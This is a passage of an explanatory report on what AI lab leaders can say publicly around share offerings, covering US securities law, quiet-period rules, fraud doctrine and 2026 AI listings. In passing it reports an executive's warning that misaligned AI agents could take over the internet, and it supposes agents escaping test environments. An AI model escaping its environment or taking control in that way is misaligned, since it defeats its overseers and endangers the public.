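# What AI lab leaders can say in public, and what their statements reveal

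## What do AI lab leaders know that outsiders do not?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Leaders of these labs often speak publicly about what their systems can do, how soon stronger ones will arrive and how dangerous those may be. Investors, lawmakers and forecasters listen because the leaders have seen evidence that nobody outside has. The leaders also have products to sell and money to raise, so they are among the people with the most to gain from what the public believes about AI.

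### The companies

Six American companies matter most here. Alphabet (the parent of Google and its lab, Google DeepMind), Meta and Microsoft were publicly traded for years before they built large AI models. Two more went public in 2026. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired his AI lab xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, on February 2 and listed its own shares on June 12, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. Its initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public, raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

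OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. In June, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (Ruwitch, 2026) described SpaceX's offering as the first of three giant AI listings expected within the year, but only two of them happened. OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), dated June 8, disclosed that the company had taken the first formal step toward listing by sending the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a draft registration statement, the document a company must file before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) had announced the same step a week earlier. In early November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would be ready to list in 2027. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reported that it was meanwhile seeking about $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation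 that could exceed $1.4 trillion.

A listed company must publish audited accounts every year, report results every quarter and disclose certain major events within days. OpenAI does not have to disclose any of this to the general public. Even for listed companies, the rules are more useful to someone interested in AI when AI makes up more of the business. Securities law mostly covers material information, meaning facts a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy or sell. A troubling test result at Google DeepMind may be too small to matter to shareholders of Alphabet, which has many other businesses, while the same result at Anthropic would concern nearly the whole company.

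The companies also differ in who controls them. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended registration statement, warned buyers that Musk's shares would let him elect a majority of the board, and that SpaceX intended to use exemptions from some of Nasdaq's governance rules. A board that owes its seats to the chief executive is probably a weak check on what the chief executive says.

### What insiders can see

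Most obviously, lab leaders know roughly what their next model can do while outsiders are still testing the last one, because a lab trains, tests and often uses a model in-house before customers get it. Leaders also know how large the next training run will be, when it will start, and which research ideas did well enough to get a share of the computing power.

Computing orders are a good guide to those plans, since a company that rents billions of dollars' worth of chips expects to use them. The terms are usually confidential, but the other party to the deal sometimes discloses them. In a passage of its registration statement quoted in cachecow's forum thread *SpaceX S-1*, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic had agreed in May 2026 to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, or roughly $45 billion in total. Anthropic was still private in May and had no duty to publish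 the price, but SpaceX was about to sell shares and included it in the filing.

Internal test results are harder to get. In an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that anyone could once look up how a model's errors fell as its developers used more computing power for training. Patel knew of no public equivalent for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Amodei answered that other companies had published such curves for mathematics contests, and that Anthropic sees the same steady gains across a wide variety of tasks. If that is right, it is strong evidence that progress will continue, but outsiders cannot plot Anthropic's curve and have to take his description on trust.

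Labs also know more than outsiders about incidents, the occasions on which a model does something harmful or unauthorised in testing or in use, because they hold the logs. Several American states have passed laws requiring some disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei names three that Anthropic supported: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. He says they are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. He calls for much more than this, including compulsory testing by qualified third parties for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, which outsiders cannot yet verify for themselves.

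Automated research may be the item that matters most to a forecaster. If AI makes a lab's own researchers much faster, better models come sooner and then speed up the research again. In the interview with Patel, Amodei said that models already wrote 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic. Patel objected that compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, have long written all the lines in some sense without replacing programmers. Amodei agreed that lines of code were "a very weak criterion" and listed harder ones: AI writing all of the lines, then doing 90% and later 100% of an engineer's whole tasks, and finally a 90% fall in demand for engineers. The share of lines is easy to count and quote, but a forecaster would rather know how much sooner a given result arrives because of AI, and estimating that requires records only the lab has.

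Still, the insider's advantage has limits. A leader sees one company's data and guesses at the rest. When Patel asked why the industry was building so many specialised training exercises, Amodei declined to speak for anyone but Anthropic. The advantage also shrinks the further ahead a leader looks, because a chief executive can know this month's test scores but has no inside information about 2035.

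### Four kinds of statement

Leaders often mix claims that need different kinds of evidence. A claim about *present capability* is already true or false when the speaker makes it, and someone with access could find out which. For example, an auditor with the companies' records could check Amodei's claim that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies.

A *timeline* claim is about when something will happen. Amodei told Patel that he was 90% confident of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He assigned about half of the remaining doubt to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan, where many advanced chips are made, and the other half to tasks whose success is hard to verify, such as writing a novel. In his essay, he calls such systems likely on a shorter timeline if the trends linking computing power to capability hold for another year or two.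 The two claims are compatible, but they are different forecasts. The ten-year forecast has a probability and a deadline, although no single outcome can prove a 90% forecast wrong, while the forecast in the essay can be scored only if the trends hold.

Claims about *risk* add a judgement of harm, and often of how well the safeguards work. Amodei believes that biological dangers "may soon follow" the cybersecurity dangers of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind. The word "may" makes this hard to test, but the statement shows which dangers he thinks are nearest.

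The last kind is a statement of *intention*, about what the company will do. The speaker has real control over the outcome and can also change course. OpenAI's plans to list are a useful case because several of its officers discussed them within a few months. In June OpenAI left the timing open and explained that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". On August 19 the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be public in 2027 if not sooner. *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported the remark the same day. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that by September 12 the chief executive had ruled out 2026, citing the work still to do on safety and with governments. These statements do not contradict one another, but the stated reason became more specific and more flattering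 between June and September. An outsider cannot tell how much of the delay is due to safety work and how much to, say, the company's finances.

### The channels, and what a falsehood costs in each

The same sentence deserves more or less trust depending on where a leader says it. The table covers the main channels under US law.

| Channel | Who checks it | What a falsehood can cost |
|---|---|---|
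| Securities filing | Company lawyers, the banks selling the shares and SEC staff; auditors check the accounts | Investor lawsuits and SEC penalties; prison for a wilful lie |
| Risk report (a lab's own published assessment of the dangers its models pose) | The lab's staff, and sometimes outside reviewers whom the lab admits | Reputation; in California, a fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| Testimony to Congress or a court | Lawmakers or opposing lawyers, through questions | Up to five years in prison for a knowing lie |
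| Essay | Usually colleagues, lawyers and communications staff | Mainly reputation |
| Interview | The interviewer, on the spot | Mainly reputation |
| Social media post | Often nobody | Mainly reputation |

The filing has the strongest checks, and this shows in its content. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, found "unvarnished disclosures" about the legal and regulatory trouble that Grok could bring. A company has good reason to include such warnings, because buyers of the shares can sue over a material untruth in a registration statement without proving intent to deceive. SEC staff comment on whether the disclosure meets the rules but do not vouch for its truth. An accurate document may also leave out something that readers wanted. Bloomberg Government reported that a shareholder group, SOC Investment Group, complained to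 the SEC four days after SpaceX's listing that the company's paperwork did not mention how many of xAI's co-founders had left.

Labs largely evaluate themselves in their risk reports. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, in a report or anywhere else, although it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum fine is tiny compared with the value of these companies. Investors briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to CBS News. The prospect of embarrassment in front of customers, regulators and its own researchers probably deters a lab more than the fine does.

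A witness who lies in testimony can also go to prison, but prosecutors must show that the witness knew the statement was false. The risk of prosecution is therefore real for a claim about what a model did last month, but very small for a claim about what models will do in five years.

Essays, interviews and posts come closest to cheap talk, meaning statements that speakers can make without penalty and listeners cannot check. But the rules against securities fraud apply to any channel if the falsehood is material to investors. After Musk posted in 2018 that he had secured the funding to take his car company, Tesla, off the stock market, he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle with the SEC. A good interviewer can also do some of the checking that listeners cannot, as Patel did on lines of code.

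### How far a statement should move an estimate

Forecasters have a standard way to turn these differences into numbers. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how probable the evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the basic law for revising probabilities, takes a simple form when one works in odds:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

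Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain lab has an unreleased model far ahead of anything on sale. The lab's chief executive then says in an interview that the company's internal results are astonishing. The forecaster estimates that a leader with such a model would say this 60% of the time, and that a leader without one would still say it 40% of the time, because enthusiasm is common in the job. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 4.5 to 7, or about 39%.

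Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 such labs, 30 have the model, and 18 of their leaders make the remark. The other 70 do not have it, and 28 of their leaders make the remark. So 18 of the 46 leaders who make the remark, or 39%, lead labs that have the model. A ratio of 10 would have raised the estimate from 30% to 81%, while a ratio of 1 would have left it at 30%, however striking the remark.

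The penalties in the table make false claims rarer, which lowers the second number in the ratio. Suppose that only 4% of leaders without the model would claim to have it in a securities filing. Lawyers and trade secrecy discourage true claims too, so perhaps only 20% of leaders with the model would describe it there. The ratio is now 5, and the claim raises the forecaster's estimate from 30% to 68%. If the filing contains no such claim, the estimate falls only to about 26%, because most companies with the model would also have kept quiet. Economists have modeled more generally when such silence is informative.

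All these percentages are invented, and finding defensible ones is the hard part in practice. It requires knowing what stops a leader from speaking, such as the quiet period around a share offering, a trade secret or a cautious lawyer, and what a listener can infer from the leader's statements given those limits.

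## What may a leader say while the company is selling shares?

The US Securities Act of 1933 is meant to let investors read a full account of a company before anyone pitches its shares to them. Section 5 of the Act therefore limits what a company may say around a share offering. Bankers call this time the quiet period and a breach of the limits gun-jumping. Even a true statement can break Section 5, because the section restricts when and how shares are pitched. Separate fraud rules cover false statements.

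Section 5 may explain why the head of an AI lab turns vague in the months before a listing, depending on the dates and the topic.

### The three phases

The first phase begins when a company decides to sell shares to the public and ends when it publicly files its registration statement. Section 5(c) bans every offer during this time, spoken or written. Outsiders don't see the decision, so they can't easily tell when the phase starts, but a company that has hired banks to run its offering is certainly in this phase.

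The second phase, or waiting period, lasts until the SEC declares the registration statement effective. The company may now make spoken offers and circulate a preliminary version of the prospectus, the part of the registration statement that goes to investors. It cannot close a sale yet, and most other written sales material is still illegal. Executives spend part of this phase on a roadshow, a series of presentations to investors.

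Once the registration statement takes effect, sales can begin. The company may then send out other written material, as long as the final prospectus comes with it or was sent earlier. Dealers in newly listed shares must keep supplying the prospectus for 25 days, and people often treat the end of those 25 days as the end of the quiet period.

The limits therefore loosen over time. Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, a blog post by a former bank employee who has money in Anthropic, makes this point and adds that the limits bind only the company and its banks. Journalists and outside analysts can keep speculating in public.

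Anthropic and OpenAI both started by sending the SEC a confidential draft, but they remained in the first phase because such a draft is legally a submission, not a filing. The public cannot read it, so investors would have nothing to check a sales pitch against. The company gets private comments from SEC staff and time to change its plans. It must make the documents public at least 15 days before the roadshow, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). OpenAI submitted its draft on June 8 and expects to be ready to list in 2027, so its leaders may spend most of a year or longer in the strictest phase.

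### What counts as an offer

The Act's definition of an offer includes every attempt to sell a security and every attempt to get someone to ask for one. The SEC and the courts have interpreted this definition broadly. According to the law firm Pillsbury's briefing *SEC Adopts Rule 163B Permitting All Issuers to Test the Waters*, they include any communication meant to stimulate market interest in "a contemplated offering or an issuer". Because this covers interest in the issuer itself, a leader who never mentions shares can still make an illegal offer by getting the public excited about the company.

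On this reading, a rousing interview about AI curing cancer could count as an offer of shares if its purpose was to interest investors in buying them. Purpose is hard to prove, so lawyers look at the timing, the audience, and whether the executive has always talked this way. A leader who has predicted cures for years is at less legal risk than one who starts a month before the listing.

### The exceptions

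Taken literally, Section 5 could stop a software company from promoting its own software. The SEC has written several exceptions, and three of the five below date from a 2005 reform.

Rule 135 lets a company announce that it is planning an offering. According to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the notice may give little more than the company's name, the basic terms, the expected timing and a brief purpose. It may not name the banks managing the offering, and it must state that it is not an offer. Anthropic's June 1 notice, which cites Rule 135, is two short paragraphs long. Another rule allows a fuller notice after filing, so when Anthropic (2026) announced its public filing on October 26, it could name Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as places to get a prospectus.

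Rule 163A is the most useful exception for someone who writes essays. As reprinted in LegalFix's *Exemption from section 5(c) of the Act for certain communications*, it protects communications made "more than 30 days before" the company files its registration statement. The communication must not refer to the offering, and the company must take reasonable steps to keep it from circulating again during those 30 days. If an executive gives an interview before that period but a magazine publishes it during the period, the interview loses the protection. Nobody can be sure that the rule covers a communication until the company files, but the company chooses the filing date and can delay it.

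Rule 163B lets a company talk to large investors before or after filing, to find out whether they would buy. The SEC calls this "testing the waters". Before the rule took effect in 2019, only "emerging growth companies", then defined as those with annual revenue below $1.07 billion, could do it. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so it would have needed Rule 163B. The company does not have to publish what it tells these investors, though it is liable if it misleads them. A fund manager may therefore have heard forecasts that a lab's leaders would not have given a journalist at the time.

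Rule 169 protects companies that do not yet report to the SEC when they release ordinary business information, such as product announcements and advertisements. The company must have a history of releasing the same kind of information in much the same way. According to the rule's text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, the information must also be meant for people "such as customers and suppliers", and not for them as investors. A model launch fits the rule easily, but a revenue figure or a forecast does not. Rule 168, which also covers forecasts and plans, is for companies that already report to the SEC.

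The difference matters for Anthropic's August 17 disclosure that its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. The blog Financial Samurai put this under Rules 168 and 169. But Rule 168 didn't apply because Anthropic was not yet a reporting company, and Rule 169 is a poor fit because a revenue total interests investors far more than customers. Rule 163A fits better because the disclosure came 70 days before the public filing. The blog had ruled out 163A on the assumption that Anthropic would file in September.

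Finally, Rule 433 covers the free writing prospectus, which is a written offer outside the official prospectus. It can be a web page, a recorded video or a magazine interview in which the company took part. A company going public for the first time can use one only after filing a registration statement, and must normally supply the latest prospectus, including a price range, with it. The company must also file the free writing prospectus with the SEC, and nothing in it may conflict with the registration statement. If it is independent journalism that the company has not paid for, the company need not supply the official prospectus and has four business days after learning of the publication to file the piece.

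A talk to a live audience counts as spoken even if the company streams it. A recorded roadshow counts as written, but a company selling ordinary shares for the first time does not have to file the recording if it makes a version available to everyone. This is probably why Anthropic's offering website has a roadshow video that anyone can watch, with a chapter on its safety research.

### What gun-jumping can cost

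Buyers can demand their money back if a sale breaks Section 5. Suppose someone paid Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share, the figure in Financer's *Anthropic IPO*, and the price later fell to $50. If a court found a violation, the buyer could return the share and collect $83 plus interest, without having to show that the company said anything false. In theory, a company could have to refund most of what it raised.

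In practice the threat is smaller, because buyers have only a year to sue and gain nothing by suing while the shares trade above the offering price. The SEC can also seek fines and court orders, and a wilful violation can lead to up to five years in prison. Its most practical tool is probably delay, because it decides when the registration statement takes effect. Salesforce had to postpone its offering in 2004 after *The New York Times* published a profile of its chief executive. A delay of a few weeks can be expensive if markets fall in the meantime, so lawyers and bankers work hard to avoid one.

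### Anthropic's calendar and Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei published two long essays on slowing AI development in the autumn of 2026, one on each side of Anthropic's offering.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Position under Section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Anthropic sends the SEC a confidential draft | First phase |
| September 12 | First essay | First phase, 44 days before the public filing |
| September 26 | 30 days before the public filing | Rule 163A no longer covers new statements |
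| October 26 | Public filing | Second phase begins |
| November 10 | Roadshow begins | Second phase, 15 days after the filing |
| November 18 | Final prospectus | Third phase |
| November 19 | Trading begins | Third phase |
| November 30 | Second essay | Third phase, 12 days after the final prospectus |
| December 13 | Dealers' 25 days end | Quiet period over, on the usual count |

The first essay's page gives only the month of publication, but Mark (2026) reposted its opening on September 12 in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Anthropic began the roadshow on the earliest day the 15-day rule allowed. Anthropic (2026) announced that day that it and some existing shareholders would sell 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each.

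A suspicious lawyer could argue that the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), conditioned the market and was therefore an offer. In it, Amodei repeated his belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and wrote that Anthropic had tried to show that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially". Many investors were waiting for the prospectus at the time.

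But Amodei's main argument was that companies must slow down. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had had incidents like the one at OpenAI that had alarmed him, though less severe. Such warnings are an unusual way to sell shares, although a reputation for prudence has commercial value too. The essay was probably not an offer of shares, but the legal standard is loose enough that a careful company would also want to qualify for an exception.

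Rule 163A is the obvious safe harbor to consider. The essay came out two weeks before the rule's 30-day cutoff, and its introduction, three-step plan and case for pacing do not mention the share sale. It makes no difference that the essay is on Amodei's personal website. A court would very likely treat it as Anthropic's statement, because he is the company's chief executive and the essay commits the company to giving outside evaluators employee-like access.

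The condition about further circulation is the hardest to meet, because the essay stayed online through October. Under Rule 433, old material in a labelled archive on a company's website counts as historical information, not a new offer, as long as nobody uses it in the offering. It is unclear whether the same exception applies to an executive's own site and under Rule 163A.

None of the other exceptions fits the first essay. It was far longer than a Rule 135 notice, and Rule 163B doesn't apply because the essay was addressed to everyone. Rule 169 covers routine facts for customers, while the essay made proposals for governments. Rule 433 was unavailable because Anthropic had not yet filed.

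The second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is easier to defend. It outlined legislation and described steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported it on November 30, when the ban on offers before filing no longer applied. Anthropic now had to report to the SEC, so it could use Rule 168, which covers news of management plans, such as the training delay. It would still need to show that it regularly releases information of this kind, and Amodei's record of essays would help. However, the banks had a 30-day option to buy up to 123.75 million more shares. If they had not yet used it in full, Anthropic was arguably still selling shares on the day the essay appeared.

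EDGAR, the SEC's public database of filings, could show whether Anthropic's lawyers thought the essays might count as written offers. It holds the registration statement, its amendments and the final prospectus. It is unknown whether it also holds a free writing prospectus for either essay, but a search of Anthropic's filings for the form type "FWP" would settle this. If Anthropic filed one of the essays, its lawyers thought that essay might be a written offer. Otherwise, they may have relied on an exception or decided that the essays were not offers, and the database would not show which.

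Both essays appeared outside the period from September 26 to November 18, when a mistake would have been most awkward. Two dates are not enough to tell whether lawyers influenced the timing. The second essay may have come later because it reports on work with outside evaluators that began after the first essay.

### Google in 2004 and SpaceX in 2026

The Information's *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period* (2026) compares two companies that said more in public than their lawyers wanted. Google's founders gave *Playboy* an interview in 2004, which the magazine published months later, just before the offering. Google's advisers feared that the SEC would delay the sale. Google printed the whole interview in an amended prospectus and warned buyers there that it might have to buy back their shares if a court found a violation. The shares rose after the listing, so buyers had little reason to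 want a refund.

Under the 2005 reform, Google could have filed the interview as a free writing prospectus within four business days and carried on with the offering. The case is therefore a poor guide to what a lab risks by giving a similar interview today, although it still frightens people. According to The Information, companies seem to have gone out of their way to respect the quiet period since then.

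SpaceX's leaders kept talking publicly about the company before and after it publicly filed to sell shares. In February, Elon Musk told Dwarkesh Patel on his podcast that he had to be careful about what he said about companies that might go public, then described how SpaceX would put data centres in space. On June 4, after the filing, SpaceX livestreamed an event at which the head of JPMorgan Chase interviewed Musk before hundreds of the bank's wealthy clients. A person who had worked on dozens of offerings told The Information, "I have never seen anything like that." SpaceX's offering website also linked to a video interview with its chief financial officer.

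Much of this may have been legal. The podcast probably came early enough for Rule 163A to protect it, if Musk's remark did not count as a reference to the offering. The livestream was a spoken offer, which the law allows after filing. The video interview was allowed as a free writing prospectus if SpaceX met the conditions. SpaceX mostly broke with custom, and its offering went ahead on June 12. The Information expects OpenAI and Anthropic to feel freer to speak as a result. Amodei's first essay is weak evidence for that prediction, because he published it before the filing and did not use it to promote the shares.

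In late May, Musk posted that SpaceX's deal to rent computing power to Anthropic was less firm than the prospectus implied. SpaceX had disclosed roughly $45 billion in revenue from the deal, but only 180 days of it was guaranteed, or about $7.4 billion at the full rate. SpaceX then added this information to its prospectus. A stricter quiet period might have kept Musk from posting, and buyers might have gone into the offering with the wrong impression.

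### What the rules actually keep quiet

The rules are strictest about statements on the investment itself. A company preparing its first offering should not tell the public what its shares are worth or how much revenue it expects in 2028. Other people supply the numbers instead. Financial Samurai describes how, in the months before Anthropic's filing, the press and shareholders circulated 2026 revenue projections of $100 billion to $120 billion that Anthropic had not confirmed. A forecaster should give such figures less weight than a filing, and should not assume the company agrees with them because it hasn't corrected them.

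Even on this subject, leaders are not always silent. OpenAI's finance chief, chief executive and president all discussed the timing of its listing between August and November. Rule 163A does not protect a statement that refers to the offering, and casual remarks are hard to fit within the limits of a Rule 135 notice. The executives still kept talking, so OpenAI's lawyers presumably thought the risk was small.

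Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have far more freedom to speak. Mondaq's *Securities Offering Reform Communications Rules* explains that large companies with an established reporting record can make offers even before they file a registration statement, although they must usually file the written offers. So the quiet period is almost never the reason the head of Google DeepMind declines to discuss a model.

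Section 5 has the least effect on what labs say about research results, safety incidents and proposals for new laws. Labs publish on these topics all year, mostly for readers who are not investors. Anthropic's statements on automated research are a good test because the subject is both commercially exciting and dangerous. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. On November 2, during the waiting period, Anthropic added a related warning to its registration statement. Rijo reports that the company expected it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The quiet period did not keep this warning from the public, and the duty to give investors a full account may have helped prompt Anthropic to disclose it.

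The rules may still affect a leader's phrasing. In September Amodei gave a timeframe of five to ten years for curing most major diseases. The excerpt from the founders' letter at the top of Anthropic's offering website says that AI could bring such cures "within reach", but gives no date. A lawyer would prefer the second version because it sets no deadline that the company could be sued for missing. The policy message did not visibly change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as saying that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only with the rest of the industry, which is close to the plan in the first essay.

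So a forecaster can infer almost nothing from a lab's refusal to discuss its revenue outlook a few weeks before listing. If the lab also stops publishing safety results or incident reports during those weeks, Section 5 does little to justify that, and another reason is more likely.

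## When is a misleading claim about AI unlawful?

The limits on promoting a share offering end soon after the listing, but the law against deceiving investors always applies, and it covers private companies too. Lying about AI is not a crime in itself, and whether a lie is unlawful depends largely on who might act on it. Federal securities law protects people who buy and sell shares, while state consumer law protects customers and sometimes the wider public. Since January 2026, a California law has also covered what labs tell anyone about catastrophic risk.

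### Rule 10b-5

The main federal rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942. It applies to "any person" (eCFR, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*), so a chief executive can be liable as well as the company. The rule bans both false statements of material fact and half-truths, which are literally true but mislead because of what they leave out.

An investor who sues under the rule must prove six things:

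1. The defendant made a false or misleading statement about a material fact.
2. The defendant knew that it was misleading, or was reckless about it. Lawyers call this state of mind *scienter*.
3. The statement was connected to the purchase or sale of a security.
4. The investor relied on it.
5. The investor lost money.
6. The falsehood caused the loss.

Suppose the head of a listed lab tells an interviewer that a new model passed every safety test, knowing that it failed several. A newspaper reveals the failures a month later and the lab's shares fall by 15%. Someone who bought shares between the interview and the newspaper report has a good case. If the shares had fallen because of a chip shortage instead, the buyer could not show that the falsehood caused the loss.

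The SEC has an easier task because it doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. Federal prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for a wilful violation, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

The rule covers unlisted shares too. When OpenAI raises money from private investors, its leaders are under the same ban as Anthropic's, but an investor would find it harder to sue them. Buyers of private shares have to show that they knew of the false statement and acted on it, while buyers of listed shares can usually rely on a legal presumption that the market price reflected the falsehood, even if they never saw the statement.

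### Which facts are material

The leading case on materiality is *Basic v. Levinson*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. Basic, a supplier to the steel industry, was in merger talks but publicly denied it three times. Shareholders who sold before Basic announced the merger missed out on a higher price. The Court adopted the reasonable-investor standard for Rule 10b-5 and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size.

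Courts have no fixed cutoff for materiality, but expected loss shows why the same flaw can be material at Anthropic and not at Alphabet. Suppose a lab finds a flaw in its main model that has a 5% chance of forcing it to withdraw the model, and withdrawal would cut the company's value by 40%. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.40, or 2% of the company's value. At a company worth $2 trillion, that is $40 billion, and investors would surely want to know about the flaw. At a conglomerate where withdrawal would cut the company's value by only 2%, the expected loss would be 0.1%.

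The Court added that Basic could have answered "no comment", because silence alone does not mislead. An executive asked about an unreleased model can therefore lawfully give the same answer.

### Opinions, half-truths and praise

Adding "I believe" to a claim gives only partial protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued over some of them. The Supreme Court explained that a statement of opinion can be unlawful if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if it misleads by leaving out something about the opinion's basis. The case concerned registration statements, but lower courts have widely applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

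In one of the Court's examples, a company may mislead investors if it calls its conduct lawful after its lawyers advised otherwise, but it need not mention that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues did not. Similarly, a chief executive who says "I believe our safeguards are adequate" probably does not have to mention a lone dissenter on the safety team. If the whole team had advised the opposite, the same statement would be legally risky.

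In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if another rule required the disclosure. Macquarie ran storage terminals for a type of fuel oil and did not tell investors that a coming international rule could destroy much of the demand. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, whereas telling them he had dessert would be a half-truth.

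A publicly listed lab that never mentions a troubling test result is fairly safe under Rule 10b-5, although the SEC can still enforce its disclosure rules. The risk under Rule 10b-5 begins when the lab discusses its tests but leaves that result out.

In 2018 Google discovered a bug in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, stated in its next two quarterly reports that the risks to its business had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue, because a warning that something *could* go wrong may mislead if it already has. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle. A lab takes a similar risk if it warns that its agents could escape from a test environment when they already have.

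Courts treat vague praise as puffery, meaning talk so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In 2009 an appeals court threw out a claim against JPMorgan Chase over statements that its risk management was "highly disciplined" and that it "set the standard" for integrity. By that logic, a lab that says "we take safety extremely seriously" runs almost no legal risk, so readers learn little from the statement. But even vague language can be unlawful if the speaker knows it is wrong. In 2000 a case went ahead because executives at the clothing retailer AnnTaylor had allegedly called its inventory "in good shape" while knowing much of it was out of date.

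### The safe harbor for forecasts

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor that gives companies two main defences when investors sue over forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. The company can label the statement as forward-looking and give meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Without such warnings, the company still wins unless the investor proves that the speaker actually knew the statement was false, and proving recklessness is not enough. In a speech or interview, an executive can refer listeners to a written document that contains the warnings.

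Tesla benefited from this after announcing in 2017 that it was on track to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year. It fell far short, and shareholders sued. An appeals court ruled against them in 2021, partly because it treated "on track" as part of the forecast rather than as a separate claim about the present. That generous reading would help a lab leader who says the company is on track for an AI milestone.

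The safe harbor excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Congress wanted stronger protection for buyers in these offerings because a company with no history of public reporting gives them less to check its forecasts against. The company must also already report to the SEC when it makes the statement. The safe harbor therefore doesn't cover OpenAI now, and it didn't cover Anthropic for Dario Amodei's September essay. Whether it covers his November essay is less clear, because Anthropic was by then a reporting company but was arguably still selling shares.

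A company outside the safe harbor can still rely on "bespeaks caution", a doctrine judges developed before the safe harbor existed. Under this doctrine, specific warnings beside a forecast can keep it from being misleading, which is one reason share-offering documents contain so many warnings. Neither protection covers a false claim about the present, and the statutory safe harbor does not stop the SEC from suing.

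### Telling some investors first

Regulation FD (short for "fair disclosure"), which took effect in 2000, bars a listed company from giving material information to selected investors or analysts before everyone else. If an executive does this deliberately, the company must publish the information at the same time. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company generally has 24 hours to publish, or until the next trading day opens if that is later. The rule doesn't cover disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential, or generally those to journalists and ordinary customers.

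Only the SEC can enforce Regulation FD, and a breach is not automatically fraud. AT&T agreed to pay $6.25 million in 2022 after the SEC accused it of privately giving analysts sales figures. OpenAI is exempt because it is private, so its leaders can brief large investors selectively. Anthropic's leaders largely lost this freedom when the company listed.

Whether a website or social media post counts as public depends mainly on whether investors know to look there. In July 2012 Reed Hastings, then chief executive of Netflix, posted on his personal Facebook page that its members had watched over a billion hours of video in June. Netflix had not told investors to expect news there. The SEC investigated but did not bring a case. In 2013 it said that companies can announce news on social media if they have told investors which accounts to follow. Later that year, Tesla told investors to follow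 Elon Musk's Twitter account.

The same question applies to the essays on Amodei's personal website. Investors might well consider the training delay in the November essay important. If Anthropic has not named the site as a place for company news, publishing such facts in a filing or press release at the same time would be safer.

### Three cases over exaggerated AI

The US government has already pursued several executives for overstating what their AI could do.

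Albert Saniger founded Nate, a private company with a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any retail site. In *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), the SEC announced civil fraud charges against him and said he had raised over $42 million. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), he claimed the app automated more than 90% of purchases, but the SEC alleged that the real rate was "essentially zero". Prosecutors alleged that workers in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. The D&O Diary (2025), a blog about executives' legal liability, put investors' losses in the tens of millions of dollars. The indictment charged him with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and sought forfeiture.

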